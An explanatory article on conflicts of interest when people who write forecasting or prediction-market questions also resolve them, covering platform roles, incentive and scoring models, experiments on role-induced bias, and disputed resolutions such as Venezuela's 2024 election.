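# Conflicts of interest when question authors resolve their own forecasting questions

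## Who writes the question, who bets and who decides

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, written precisely enough that people can check the answer afterwards. Forecasters answer with probabilities or bets. Once the event happens or the deadline passes, somebody declares the official answer, called the resolution. Every score and payout depends on it. The person who declares it may have written the question, may hold a bet on it, or may have publicly predicted the answer. Any of these can create a conflict of interest by giving that person a reason to prefer one answer.

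On a prediction market, people trade shares in the possible answers to a question. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*, from the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, likens these markets to stock markets for beliefs about future events. Polymarket and Kalshi take real money, while Manifold uses a play currency called mana, which users can't convert to cash. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users enter probabilities instead of betting, and the site keeps score. Researchers run similar forecasting tournaments.

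### One question from draft to resolution

Metaculus ran a question on whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. Taking this simple yes-or-no question from a draft to an answer required four roles.

The question author is the person or organisation that writes the question and its rules. On Metaculus, staff write many questions, and any logged-in user can propose one. Moderators choose among users' proposals and help edit them. Most of the work is in writing the resolution criteria, which define what counts as each answer. An author writing about unemployment has to decide which rate to use (seasonally adjusted or unadjusted), whether later revisions matter, and whether "through November" includes the November figure, which comes out in December. Polymarket Guide's *Rules* divides a typical Polymarket rule set into background, resolution criteria, additional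 rules for unexpected cases, and a resolution source. Its example is a market on how many "Gold Cards" Donald Trump would sell in 2025. The background describes the plan to offer a path to US citizenship for $5 million, and the criteria depend on the number of people who buy a card. Metaculus treats background only as context, and the criteria take precedence if the two conflict.

The resolution source is the publication, dataset or official body whose report settles the question. For a question about US unemployment, the natural source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that publishes the rate. Somebody else decides the question by comparing that rate with the criteria.

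Once the question is written, a forecaster on Metaculus enters a probability and can revise it until the question closes. A trader on a market buys and sells shares over the same period.

The resolver is whoever decides how the question came out. In this case the unemployment rate dropped below 5% before the deadline, and the question resolved No. Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve its public questions, although the site assigns a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to rule, to a small number of questions it considers especially important. If an administrator had entered Yes, that would have been a misresolution, a resolution that contradicts the criteria as written. Metaculus can correct such errors by resolving a question again. Some markets also allow disputes, which are formal challenges to a proposed resolution.

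### Prices, payouts and scores

Suppose traders had bet on the same unemployment question. A Yes share would pay $1 if the question resolved Yes and nothing if it resolved No, and a No share would do the reverse. On the standard reading, which Polymarket gives, a Yes price of $0.65 means the market's estimate of the chance is about 65%. Somebody who believes the chance is 65% expects a Yes share to return 65 cents, so they would consider it cheap below that price and expensive above it. In Manifold's example, the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%. A buyer then gains 10 cents a share on average, and such purchases push the price up towards 60 cents. Fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money for months all make the price a less accurate measure of what traders believe, but it works well enough for ordinary use.

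Strictly speaking, traders price the chance that the resolver will declare Yes. This is usually the same as the chance of the event, but the two differ when traders doubt the resolver.

A trader who bought 100 No shares at 35 cents would have paid $35. The No resolution would have returned $100, a profit of $65, whereas a Yes resolution would have lost the trader the whole $35. Polymarket creates one Yes share and one No share from each dollar that traders put up, so the winners' payout comes from money that both sides have already deposited. Kalshi's 2022 contract filing with its US regulator describes the same structure, in which one side receives a fixed payment and the other receives nothing.

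A few resolutions pay between nothing and $1. A Manifold creator can resolve a yes-or-no market to a percentage. According to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, some of its contracts settle at the last fair market price or at 50–50 in special circumstances, such as when an athlete does not play.

In a tournament, a question's resolution is used to score the forecasts. Many research tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). An 80% forecast that unemployment will stay above 5% scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the question resolves No and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it resolves Yes. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Organisers average the scores over many questions. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction, the combined forecast of its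 users.

Average scores from different sites are hard to compare because the sites host different kinds of questions. When a critic compared Metaculus's score of 0.111 with Manifold's 0.168, Manifold co-founder James Grugett conceded that Metaculus did better but pointed out that Manifold has a great many personal questions, which tend to get worse scores than objective questions about science.

Sometimes the resolver annuls the question, which many sites write as N/A, instead of declaring an answer. On Manifold, annulment returns traders' mana and takes back the profit of anyone who sold shares earlier, which can leave an account below zero. Only moderators and staff can annul a question there. On a forecasting site, the question drops out of the scores. Annulment still makes some people better off and others worse off. The trader with 100 No shares, for example, would get $35 back instead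 of collecting $100.

A question is ambiguous when its criteria allow more than one reasonable resolution. Metaculus uses "Ambiguous" slightly differently, for questions where the facts are unclear. Since April 2023, it has had a separate "Annulled" resolution for cases where the facts are clear but the question is flawed. It doesn't score questions resolved either way.

### Self-resolution and stakes

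Self-resolution means that the person resolving a question wrote it, or has forecast or bet on it. Often the same person has done both. Grugett has written that Manifold made it normal for a user to "create a market, trade in it, and then resolve it", and recalls that at the start almost everybody who heard the idea thought it was crazy. But an author can also resolve a question without having bet on it, and a trader can vote on how to resolve a market that someone else wrote.

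How much self-resolution matters depends on the stake, which is anything the resolver gains or loses by the answer. Metaculus lets its users write private questions, forecast on them and resolve them whenever they like, and those forecasts do not count towards the user's overall score or ranking. That is self-resolution with very little riding on it. Where something does ride on it, the stake is usually one of these:

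- Money. A Manifold creator who holds 300 Yes shares in their own market receives 300 mana by resolving Yes and nothing by resolving No. With dollars the arithmetic is the same and the temptation presumably larger.
- Score. A forecaster marking their own list of predictions gave one event a 90% chance. If they count it as having happened, it adds a Brier score of 0.01. If they don't, it adds 0.81.
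- Reputation. An economist who has spent a year warning of a recession writes a question on whether one will occur, and later rules on it. The economist has no bet, but a No would be embarrassing.
- Cause. A campaigner for animal welfare resolves a question on whether a supermarket chain kept its promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens. One of the two answers is more useful to the campaign.

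A single resolver can have several of these interests at once, and they may favour different rulings. Manifold expects creators with good reputations to attract followers, favourable reviews and more trading on their questions. Concern for reputation can therefore give creators a reason to rule against their own bets when the facts require it.

People other than the resolver can have stakes too. Kalshi prohibits employees of a source agency from trading contracts that depend on that agency's data, and its list of agencies includes the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the academy that awards the Oscars. The same rule bars anyone who has material non-public information about a contract or can influence its outcome. An insider trades on early knowledge and a manipulator changes the event itself, whereas a conflicted resolver can change the recorded outcome without affecting the event. Manifold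 suggests that people bet Yes on their own goals to motivate themselves. This works as intended when a bettor trains for a marathon and finishes it, but a bettor who drops out could still resolve the market Yes and profit from a false result.

### Conflict of interest and bias

A resolver who has bet on a question has a conflict of interest, whether or not the bet affects the ruling. The platform's rules and the resolver's trading history are enough to establish it. Bias is a tendency to rule differently than the resolver would with nothing at stake. Showing bias requires a comparison, for example with how disinterested people rule when they read the same criteria, or with the resolver's own record on questions where they had no bet.

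A conflict of interest and a biased resolution can each occur without the other. An author who holds Yes shares has a conflict, but does nothing wrong by resolving Yes when the official figure leaves no room for doubt. A resolver with no bet may still lean towards Yes for years by carelessly relying on headlines instead of checking the criteria.

An incorrect resolution is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because people also misread tables and miss deadlines by accident. A resolver can also be biased without contradicting the criteria, by choosing the profitable reading of an ambiguous question.

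The distinction also applies to how platforms describe themselves. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* describes the exchange's approach to determining outcomes as unbiased, which is a claim about effect. The company also drafts the contracts whose outcomes it determines, which is a fact about its situation. Both can be true, and evidence for one does little to settle the other.

### The roles on each platform

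Of the three markets, Manifold gives the author the most power, since whoever creates a market resolves it and moderators step in only in exceptional cases. In a 2025 settlement agreement with the Ontario Securities Commission, *In the Matter of Blockratize Inc. and Adventure One QSS Inc*, the two companies that had operated Polymarket accepted that they created each of its contracts between June 2020 and May 2023. Their own staff settled disputes until early 2022, when UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on contested outcomes, took over. Today anyone can propose an outcome on Polymarket by posting a bond, typically $750, and the token holders vote only if traders dispute two proposals in a row. Markets on whether an asset's price will go up or down skip this process and settle automatically from a price feed. The UMA procedure applies to Polymarket's international site,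 not to its US arm, which is under a federal regulator (InGame, *Polymarket Review*).

Kalshi's members or researchers suggest a market. Its Contracts Team then vets the suggestion and drafts the terms, according to Kalshi's *Where do markets come from*. Kalshi's markets team finalises the result. Underdog, which offers Kalshi's markets, tells its customers in *How Markets Are Settled* that an Outcome Review Committee at the exchange settles them.

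An AI benchmark, a set of test tasks for AI models, has the same roles as a forecasting question. Somebody writes the tasks, models attempt them, and a person or a program marks the answers against a key. When a developer builds the benchmark and also enters its own model, one company fills most of the roles.

| Setting | Question author | Forecaster or trader | Resolver | Resolution source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
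| Manifold | Any user | Any user, including the author | The author; moderators can overrule | Whatever the author names, or the author's own judgment |
| Metaculus (public questions) | Staff, or users subject to moderators' review | Users | Administrators; a Resolution Council for a few questions | The source in the criteria |
| Polymarket (international site) | The operator | Traders | Anyone who posts a bond; UMA token holders after two disputes | The source in the market's rules; a price feed for up-or-down markets |
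| Kalshi | Kalshi's Contracts Team | Members | Kalshi | The source agency in the contract |
| Typical research tournament | The organisers | Volunteers or paid participants | The organisers, or judges they appoint | Official data or news reports |
| Developer-made AI benchmark | The developer | AI models, including the developer's own | The developer's staff, grading program or AI judge | The developer's answer key |

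## How a stake can change a resolution

Suppose the animal-welfare campaigner writes a market on whether a supermarket chain will stop selling eggs from caged hens by 31 December. They buy 300 Yes shares at 40 cents each and will resolve the market themselves. If the chain breaks its promise, they could falsely declare a Yes. They can also influence the answer much earlier, often without writing anything untrue.

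### Where an interested author can act

An author has four opportunities: writing the criteria, clarifying them later, choosing when to close and resolve the question, and giving the verdict.

In this market, the wording might cover only boxed eggs, or it might include the egg in the chain's own cakes. If the campaigner knows that the cake supplier still buys from caged farms, they can make Yes much more likely by choosing the narrow definition. Traders can read the definition before they bet, which limits the harm to them. People who see only the title and the price may still be misled about what the chain is doing.

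Clarifications come after people have bet. In November a trader asks whether cakes count, and the campaigner, who now owns 300 shares, has to answer. Either answer changes the value of shares that traders already hold. The campaigner also knows the answer before anyone else and could buy more shares before posting it.

The date of the ruling can matter too. The chain might announce in December that it has kept its promise, with an independent inspection due in February. A campaigner who wants a Yes can resolve the question based on the announcement or, if the announcement is disappointing, wait for the inspection. A resolver who rules as soon as the evidence is favorable but waits when it is unfavorable gets several chances at the answer they want. Waiting also ties up other traders' money, and some of them will sell at a discount to get it back.

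The resolver may be able to annul a question instead of resolving it Yes or No. If the chain broke its promise, a No costs the campaigner the $120 they paid for their shares, whereas annulment returns it. On Manifold, a moderator would have to agree to the annulment, but someone who grades their own list of predictions can annul one without permission.

### When a false answer pays

A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, helps to separate the things that matter. Suppose the correct answer is No and the resolver holds q Yes shares, which pay $1 each after a Yes. Let o be the chance that somebody overturns a false Yes. Let L be the expected penalty for giving one, in dollars, including suspension, lost followers and the resolver's own discomfort at lying. The resolver gains from a false Yes if

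q(1 − o) > L.

The price they paid for the shares does not appear, because they have spent that money whichever way they rule.

The question is clear when an official inspection has found caged eggs on the shelves. A false Yes then has a 95% chance of being overturned and an expected penalty of $100. On 300 shares, it brings in 300 × 0.05 = $15 on average, far less than the penalty. The resolver would need more than 2,000 shares to make a profit on average.

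Suppose instead that the only caged eggs are in the cakes, and the criteria do not mention cakes. Complaints are less likely to succeed, so o might be 20%. The penalty might be only $30, because other users can't easily tell a self-interested reading from an honest one. Resolving Yes now brings in 300 × 0.80 = $240. The ambiguity weakens both safeguards, and the ruling may not count as a misresolution.

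A campaigner may prefer annulment to a false Yes even though it pays less. Annulment refunds $120. If moderators would reverse it 10% of the time and the expected penalty is $10, it is worth 0.9 × $120 − $10 = $98. A false Yes pays $300, but with a 50% chance of reversal and an expected penalty of $100, it is worth 0.5 × $300 − $100 = $50.

Someone who buys shares intending to resolve the question falsely has to subtract the price per share, c, so the condition becomes q(1 − o − c) > L. If shares cost 10 cents and the chance of reversal is 50%, each share brings an expected profit of 40 cents before the penalty. Cheaper shares make the plan more tempting, but Yes shares are usually cheap when the answer is plainly No, which is when a false Yes is easiest to challenge.

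The same reasoning applies to other stakes if the resolver's gain replaces the value of the shares. When a forecaster marks their own list of predictions, the gain is a better Brier score, and o is zero if nobody else checks the list.

### The effect on prices

Traders who suspect that a resolver leans one way will allow for it in what they pay. Let a be the chance that the outcome turns out ambiguous, and b the chance that the resolver rules an ambiguous case Yes. Let π be the chance of Yes if the outcome is clear. Ignoring fees, a Yes share is worth

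p = (1 − a)π + ab.

If π = 0.60, a = 0.10, and the resolver is equally likely to rule an ambiguous case Yes or No, then b is 0.5 and the price is 0.54 + 0.05 = 0.59. If the resolver would rule Yes in nine of ten ambiguous cases, b is 0.9 and the price is 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63. The chain is no more likely to keep its promise in the second case, but a newspaper that quoted the market would report a higher chance, and no one could tell why from the price alone.

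The distortion can't exceed a, the chance that the question turns out to be ambiguous. If that chance is 2%, even a completely partisan resolver moves the price by less than two points. If a is 0.40, the same change in b moves the price from 0.56 to 0.72.

Whether anyone loses money depends on what traders know. If they all know about the resolver's lean, No shares cost what they are worth, 37 cents, and the only harm is that the price is a less useful forecast. If they expect a neutral resolver, they pay 41 cents for No shares worth 37, and the resolver can buy Yes shares worth 63 cents for 59.

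### The effect on scores

Random mistakes are a useful baseline. Suppose the resolver flips a share ε of the answers at random. A forecast is calibrated if events given a probability f happen a share f of the time. The expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast is f(1 − f) when every answer is correct. Random flips raise it to

f(1 − f) + ε(1 − 2f)².

With f = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the score rises from 0.0475 to 0.088, so one wrong answer in twenty nearly doubles it. The score for a 50% forecast doesn't change, so random errors mostly hurt confident forecasters. A forecaster who knew about the errors would do best to say 90.5%, the chance that the recorded answer will be Yes, instead of 95%.

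Biased errors affect scores differently from random ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events, and 60 of them happen. If the questions are graded correctly, the forecaster scores 0.250, the same as someone who answered 50% every time. The table compares several ways of grading the same questions, using average results for the two random cases.

| Grading | Hits | Hit rate | Brier score |
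|---|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | 60 of 100 | 60% | 0.250 |
| Ten answers flipped at random | 58 of 100 | 58% | 0.258 |
| Ten misses counted as hits | 70 of 100 | 70% | 0.210 |
| Ten misses annulled | 60 of 90 | 67% | 0.223 |
| Ten questions annulled at random | 54 of 90 | 60% | 0.250 |

Ten errors in an overconfident forecaster's favour make them look perfectly calibrated, whereas ten random errors make them look slightly worse. Selectively annulling questions achieves more than half of that improvement without any false answers.

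Annulment is also harder to object to, because most questions have some flaw if one looks closely, so each of the ten annulments may be defensible on its own. The bias comes from looking for flaws only among the misses. An outsider could detect it by comparing how often the forecaster annuls hits and misses, if the annulled questions stay on the record.

Biased errors remain a problem however many questions are collected. Over a thousand questions, the effect of random errors is fairly predictable, so an analyst who knows the error rate can allow for it. Random errors also lower the scores of rivals who answered the same questions by a similar amount. But errors that favour one person keep adding to that person's advantage. In a prediction market, biased errors move money from one side to the other and give traders a reason to study the resolver instead of the event.

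### Models of traders who also decide the outcome

Researchers call it outcome manipulation when a trader can partly determine the result they have bet on. In the usual examples, the trader changes the event itself, as when an engineer bets that a product will be late and then delays it. The same theory covers traders who vote on how a question resolves.

One response is to design payments that never reward harmful actions. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, considered an organisation that pays n people for predictions and wants to give none of them a reason for sabotage. They identified all the scoring rules that meet this condition within the standard class under which honest forecasts earn the most. They also proved that, in the worst case, these rules cost the organisation more than ordinary payments by a factor that grows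 in proportion to n. Protecting against every forecaster is therefore expensive in a large market. If the only worry is a single resolver, keeping that person from betting is much cheaper.

*Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, models two people, Alice and Bob, who can bet on an outcome they decide. Each receives private evidence pointing to Yes or No. Alice trades first, with an automated market maker that always quotes a price, starting at 0.50. Bob may or may not trade after her. Both then vote, and a share pays the average vote, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. Alice always acts strategically. Bob does so only if he has traded, and otherwise votes according to his evidence. Neither faces a penalty for a dishonest vote.

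After pushing the price up, Alice does best to vote Yes whatever her evidence, so Bob can infer her vote from the price. If she has raised it only moderately (up to 0.75 under one common pricing rule), he does best to push it all the way to 1 and vote Yes too. If she has raised it further, he makes more by voting No.

The result depends on how likely Bob is to trade. If he is likely enough to trade, Alice moves the price to the level at which he will join her, and they split a profit at the market maker's expense. Under the same rule, she takes 75% of it. The final price predicts the outcome perfectly because they have arranged the outcome, but Bob's evidence affects neither his trade nor his vote. If Bob will probably stay out of the market, Alice must guess his honest vote. Her price then equals her real expectation of the result, and observers can usually work out what evidence she had.

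Alice's price is informative only if Bob is very likely to stay out. In one example, where she believes there is a 75% chance that his evidence points to Yes, the chance that he stays out must exceed about 95%. The model is small and leaves out reputation and appeals, but Chakraborty and Das sketch a version with additional voters who never trade. They find the same two kinds of result, although Bob's behaviour then reveals some of his evidence.

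An organiser could also pay voters enough to make honesty their best choice, as *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) proposes. Its market has m arbiters, who may hold shares, and each share pays the fraction of a dollar equal to the fraction of arbiters who vote Yes. If six of ten arbiters vote Yes, a share pays 60 cents. One dishonest vote can therefore change a share's value by only 1/m of a dollar, whereas a deciding vote under majority rule could change it by the whole dollar.

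The arbiters also receive a separate payment, which trading fees fund. The system pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays them only if their votes agree. It pays more for agreement on the less expected answer, so that voting with the likely majority is not automatically the best strategy. The size of the payments also depends on a constant k, which the organiser chooses.

How well this works depends on how clear the question is. Freeman and colleagues measure clarity with δ, the probability that another arbiter saw evidence for Yes if you did, minus the probability that they saw evidence for Yes if you saw evidence for No. δ is close to 1 for a question about who won a basketball final. It is lower for a question about whether a presidential candidate lied in a debate, because people who watched the same debate can disagree.

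An arbiter with n shares gains n/m dollars by voting dishonestly, and loses kδ/2 on average in agreement payments. Honesty is the better choice if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives

k ≥ 2n/(mδ).

With 500 shares, ten arbiters and δ = 1, an arbiter gains $50 by lying, and k has to be at least $100. If δ falls to 0.25, k has to be at least $400. Adding arbiters does not reduce the total the organiser may have to pay, mk, which stays at 2n/δ. Each arbiter then has less influence and needs a smaller payment, but there are more of them to pay.

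The cost is affordable under some conditions. Freeman and colleagues calculate that a fee of roughly 4–5% is enough on a perfectly clear question where no arbiter accounts for more than 0.1% of the money at risk. This assumes the worst case, in which an arbiter buys all their shares at the lowest possible price. If traders can enter the market only once, a fee below 5% can be enough even if an arbiter accounts for 2% of the money.

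The scheme needs a limit on each arbiter's spending, because an arbiter with unlimited money could always hold enough shares to make lying worthwhile. That limit is hard to enforce when traders are anonymous. Freeman and colleagues suggest assigning arbiters only after trading closes, so that nobody can buy shares in a market knowing they will rule on it. Even then, honesty is the best choice for an arbiter only if the other arbiters are honest, and they could all do better by coordinating on an answer that ignores the evidence. The scheme also doesn't help when the author is the only resolver, because there is no second arbiter to compare them with and their vote alone changes each share's payout by a full dollar.

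### Bias without deceit

These models assume that resolvers know the right answer and calculate whether to give it. Psychologists and economists have found that people can also come to believe the answer that suits them.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports an experiment in which 98 business students took part in a mock lawsuit over a road accident. The researchers randomly assigned each student to be the defendant or the plaintiff, who was claiming $100,000. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and then predicted the award of a judge who had also read it. The judge had awarded $30,560. Although students earned money or course credit for an accurate guess, plaintiffs in the 26 pairs that received no further instructions predicted $21,783 more than defendants on average.

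The other 23 pairs had first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Their predictions differed by only $4,676, and 4% of the pairs failed to settle the dispute, compared with 35% of the others. In earlier work by the same group, telling people about the bias had made no difference on its own. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think that they were immune.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the effect to selective evaluation of information. If that is right, people should be less biased when they learn their role only after reading the evidence. A 1995 experiment on the same lawsuit found that people settled more often when they learned their role afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Their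 statistical comparison favoured the hypothesis of no effect, although they consider the replication successful overall. The original figures for settlement are probably too high.

People can develop this kind of bias without any money at stake. In a classroom exercise reported in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students held a mock Supreme Court argument in an insider-trading case. They were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as judges. In most classes, they predicted the winner within 40 minutes of getting their roles. About 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges.

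Some of the students first read a reminder that they should now answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among these students and 31 among comparable students who saw no reminder. The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect, but the result gives little reason to think that asking a resolver to be impartial is enough to remove bias. Spamann points out that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

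Resolving an ambiguous question resembles auditing, since auditors also apply written standards to facts that do not quite fit them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but the auditors were experienced, and nobody was paying them to favour the company.

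Moore and colleagues then tested the effect of money in a second experiment with 112 people, some of whom acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. Each agent also gave a valuation that neither client would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to the estimate of a panel of experts. The experts estimated $14 million. The sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought that their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.1 million, but on average they were $4.2 million below the experts.

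Some of these agents received a fixed fee, while others earned more if their client got a good price or was pleased with them. How they were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations. With 56 agents and payments of a few dollars, this is weak evidence that the size of a stake doesn't matter. But it suggests that being on one side can be enough to bias someone, so a resolver with a very small bet may be less safe than the incentive model implies.

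Most of these experiments measured predictions or valuations, which leave plenty of room for opinion, but *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2013) describes a study that measured verdicts. Participants with assigned roles gave their own verdicts after reading the evidence, and these leaned towards the side they had been given. A resolver who only has to copy an unemployment rate from an official table has much less room for opinion, so the findings seem most relevant to ambiguous questions, where the resolver has to choose between readings.

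None of the participants was resolving a forecasting question, and most were students in short exercises. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so the role must have caused the difference in judgement, but real bettors choose their own side. An author may buy Yes shares because they always understood the criteria to exclude cakes, and later rule Yes for the same reason. In a resolver's record, rulings would therefore tend to match bets even if the money had no influence.

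Raising the penalty L will do little to prevent sincere bias, because the resolver does not think their answer is false. A resolver could easily adapt the exercise that worked in the mock lawsuit by writing down, before ruling, the best case for the answer that would lose them money. Having someone without a bet decide instead avoids relying on the resolver's self-awareness.

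## Ambiguous criteria and contested sources

A resolver who wants a particular answer needs some leeway to give it, which can come from unclear criteria or from a source that people doubt or can tamper with. Neutral resolvers face the same problems, because question authors write the rules before anyone knows what will happen.

### Where the discretion comes from

Some words seem clear until an event only partly fits them. In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and people who had bet on Polymarket that the United States would invade Venezuela expected to win. The market settled as No, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as 'No'*. One critic argued that seizing a country's leader and promising to run the country ought to count as an invasion, though someone else could fairly call it a raid. Traders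 also argued about whether Volodymyr Zelensky's outfit at a NATO summit was a suit.

Unforeseen events can make a question hard to resolve even when its wording is clear. Traders on Manifold bet on how much of a particular day would pass before somebody pressed a button that took down a web forum's front page. The page went down within hours, apparently because a bug let unauthorised users press the button, and the organisers restored it. The market's creator first decided that this press didn't count and kept the market open, so the price moved against traders who had bet on an early shutdown. The creator later annulled the market.

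A source may also decline to report the outcome. TradeSports, an early betting exchange, had a contract on whether North Korea would fire a test missile out of its own airspace by a certain date, with the US Department of Defense as the source. North Korea launched a missile, but the department, citing national security, would not say where it had gone. TradeSports resolved the contract No, and its spokesman said that traders were obliged to know the rules before ordering.

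Question authors can specify in advance how a question resolves if its sources are silent or disagree. Fortune (2024) reported that Polymarket's market on the 2024 US presidential election would pay out once the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate, and that if they never agreed, it would stay open until the inauguration and pay out on whoever took office. Under this rule, disagreement among the three would have delayed the payout without giving anyone discretion over the result.

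It can be unclear which date counts for a deadline, since most sources report an event some time after it happens. Polymarket had a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any. UMA's token holders voted to uphold a resolution of No. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, one trader argued that the market should have been resolved by the date of the transaction, not the date of its disclosure. Another, who claimed to have lost $500,000, said that Polymarket had kept the market open for betting on 1 June and then changed the rules.

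A reporting lag does less harm when the rules make it predictable. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether the US strategic oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April 2026. The government had announced in March that it would release 172 million barrels, so most traders expected No. But the official report uses the level at 7 a.m. on Fridays, and the figure for the relevant Friday, 415.44 million barrels, did not yet reflect the withdrawals. An AI trading program that had accounted for the timing bought Yes shares at 12 cents and sold them the next day at 87. The resolver had nothing to decide, but anyone who took the price as a forecast of the physical oil supply would have misread it.

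### The letter and the intent

Detailed rules reduce the resolver's discretion, but each added condition can make the official answer differ from the one people wanted. Kalshi had a market on whether the US government would forgive student loan debt. The rules defined broad relief with some care and required it to come through an executive order or a law. The government then announced relief by another route, and many people who had correctly predicted it lost their bets.

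*Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on how to resolve forecasts, compares this problem to accounting. American accounting standards put most of the detail into rules written in advance, while international standards rely more on general principles that people apply as cases arise. The essay argues that forecasters usually choose detailed rules without weighing the alternative.

The gun control question "Will Democrats pass H.R.2280 with 51 votes in the Senate?" is precise, but the answer is No if Congress folds the bill into a larger one. Asking about "a bill such as H.R.2280" is closer to what most people want to know, though the resolver must then decide which bills are similar enough.

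A sensible compromise is to follow a question's wording unless it is ambiguous, and then follow the author's intent. But people disagree about which wording is ambiguous. One Metaculus forecaster recalled a question that had seemed completely unambiguous to them and to its author until another forecaster found it confusing. Appeals to intent work best in a small group whose members already think alike, so they are less suited to a public market with thousands of strangers.

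Relying on intent is also a problem when the author resolves the question. Authors know best what they meant, but nobody can check their account. If they have bet since writing the question, they may sincerely remember meaning whatever now suits them, much as the mock litigants came to believe their own side's case. An author can avoid most of this problem by stating the question's purpose in the criteria before anyone bets.

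### One election on three platforms

Forecasting platforms had to name a winner of Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 even though the result was disputed. The National Electoral Council (CNE), which is aligned with Nicolás Maduro, declared him the winner with about 51% of the vote, against 44% for the opposition's Edmundo González. GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?* reported that the opposition and several world leaders rejected this result and that independent exit polls contradicted it.

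| Platform | Decisive wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | "Resolves to the person the CNE declares as winner" | The criteria point to Maduro |
| Metaculus | "official results released by the National Electoral Council of Venezuela or other credible sources" | Resolved to Maduro |
| Polymarket | "official information from Venezuela" as the primary source, though "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice" | Paid out on González |

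The resolver had no choice under Manifold's criteria, because the question was about the council's declaration. It would resolve the same way whether the count was honest or fabricated. A forecast of what a pro-government council will announce is therefore weak evidence of how people voted.

Polymarket's criteria included two kinds of evidence but did not say what to do if they conflicted. The word "primary" suggests that official information should prevail, while "also suffice" suggests that credible reporting is enough on its own. The price of Maduro shares rose to 95% after the council's announcement, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*, and then somebody disputed the outcome. On the Thursday after the vote, the US government said that González had won (GZERO Media, *US declares Edmundo González rightful winner of Venezuela election*), and by 5 August Maduro's price had fallen to 57%. The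 market paid out on González a day later, with about $6.1 million bet. According to CriptoNoticias, Polymarket maintained that credible reports were enough to establish a winner.

The word "primary" somewhat strengthens the case for Maduro, but the criteria allow either reading, so it is hard to call the payout a clear misresolution. Metaculus's wording was similarly ambiguous because it listed the council or "other credible sources", and its administrators chose the council. The two platforms therefore gave opposite answers about the same event despite nearly the same ambiguity. The choice of resolver mattered at least as much as the text, though this does not mean that either resolver was protecting a bet.

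### How common disputes are

Venezuela was an unusual case. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) covers 802,863 Polymarket markets that resolved between January 2023 and May 2026. For 529,408 of them, the records show whether anyone formally challenged a proposed outcome. Traders disputed 1,634 of those, or 0.31%. The disputed markets tended to be large, however, and accounted for 8.6% of the trading volume among markets with dispute records.

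The rate varies with the kind of source that settles the market.

| Resolution source | Markets | Dispute rate |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Official sports results | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial-market data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| Market description only | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment-industry references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

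The highest dispute rate is nearly fifty times the lowest, but the highest is based on 18 disputes and the lowest on about three. In a safer comparison between larger groups, traders disputed markets that relied only on their own description more than four times as often as markets with official sports results. The rate was also high, at 1.64%, for markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a keyword, which require the resolver to interpret media coverage.

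Most markets in the sample are about cryptocurrency prices and sports. Politics and media make up 2.5%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to questions like the Venezuelan one. Disputes are also an imperfect sign of ambiguity. Traders may let a doubtful ruling pass because they have too little at stake to justify posting a bond, and they sometimes challenge a ruling that was right or merely early.

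### What disputed markets have in common

To find out whether the contracts themselves differ, Mahrous and Di Pietro compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Their sample had 1,634 disputed markets and 6,520 controls. Without matching, the comparison would mostly show differences between topics, since politics is more contentious than tennis, for example.

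Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in a contract's rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, with a plausible range of 14% to 34%. The researchers had matched contracts on source type, so they estimated the difference between sources separately. After adjusting for topic and quarter, they found that the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for contracts with no source they could identify as for those with a mechanical feed.

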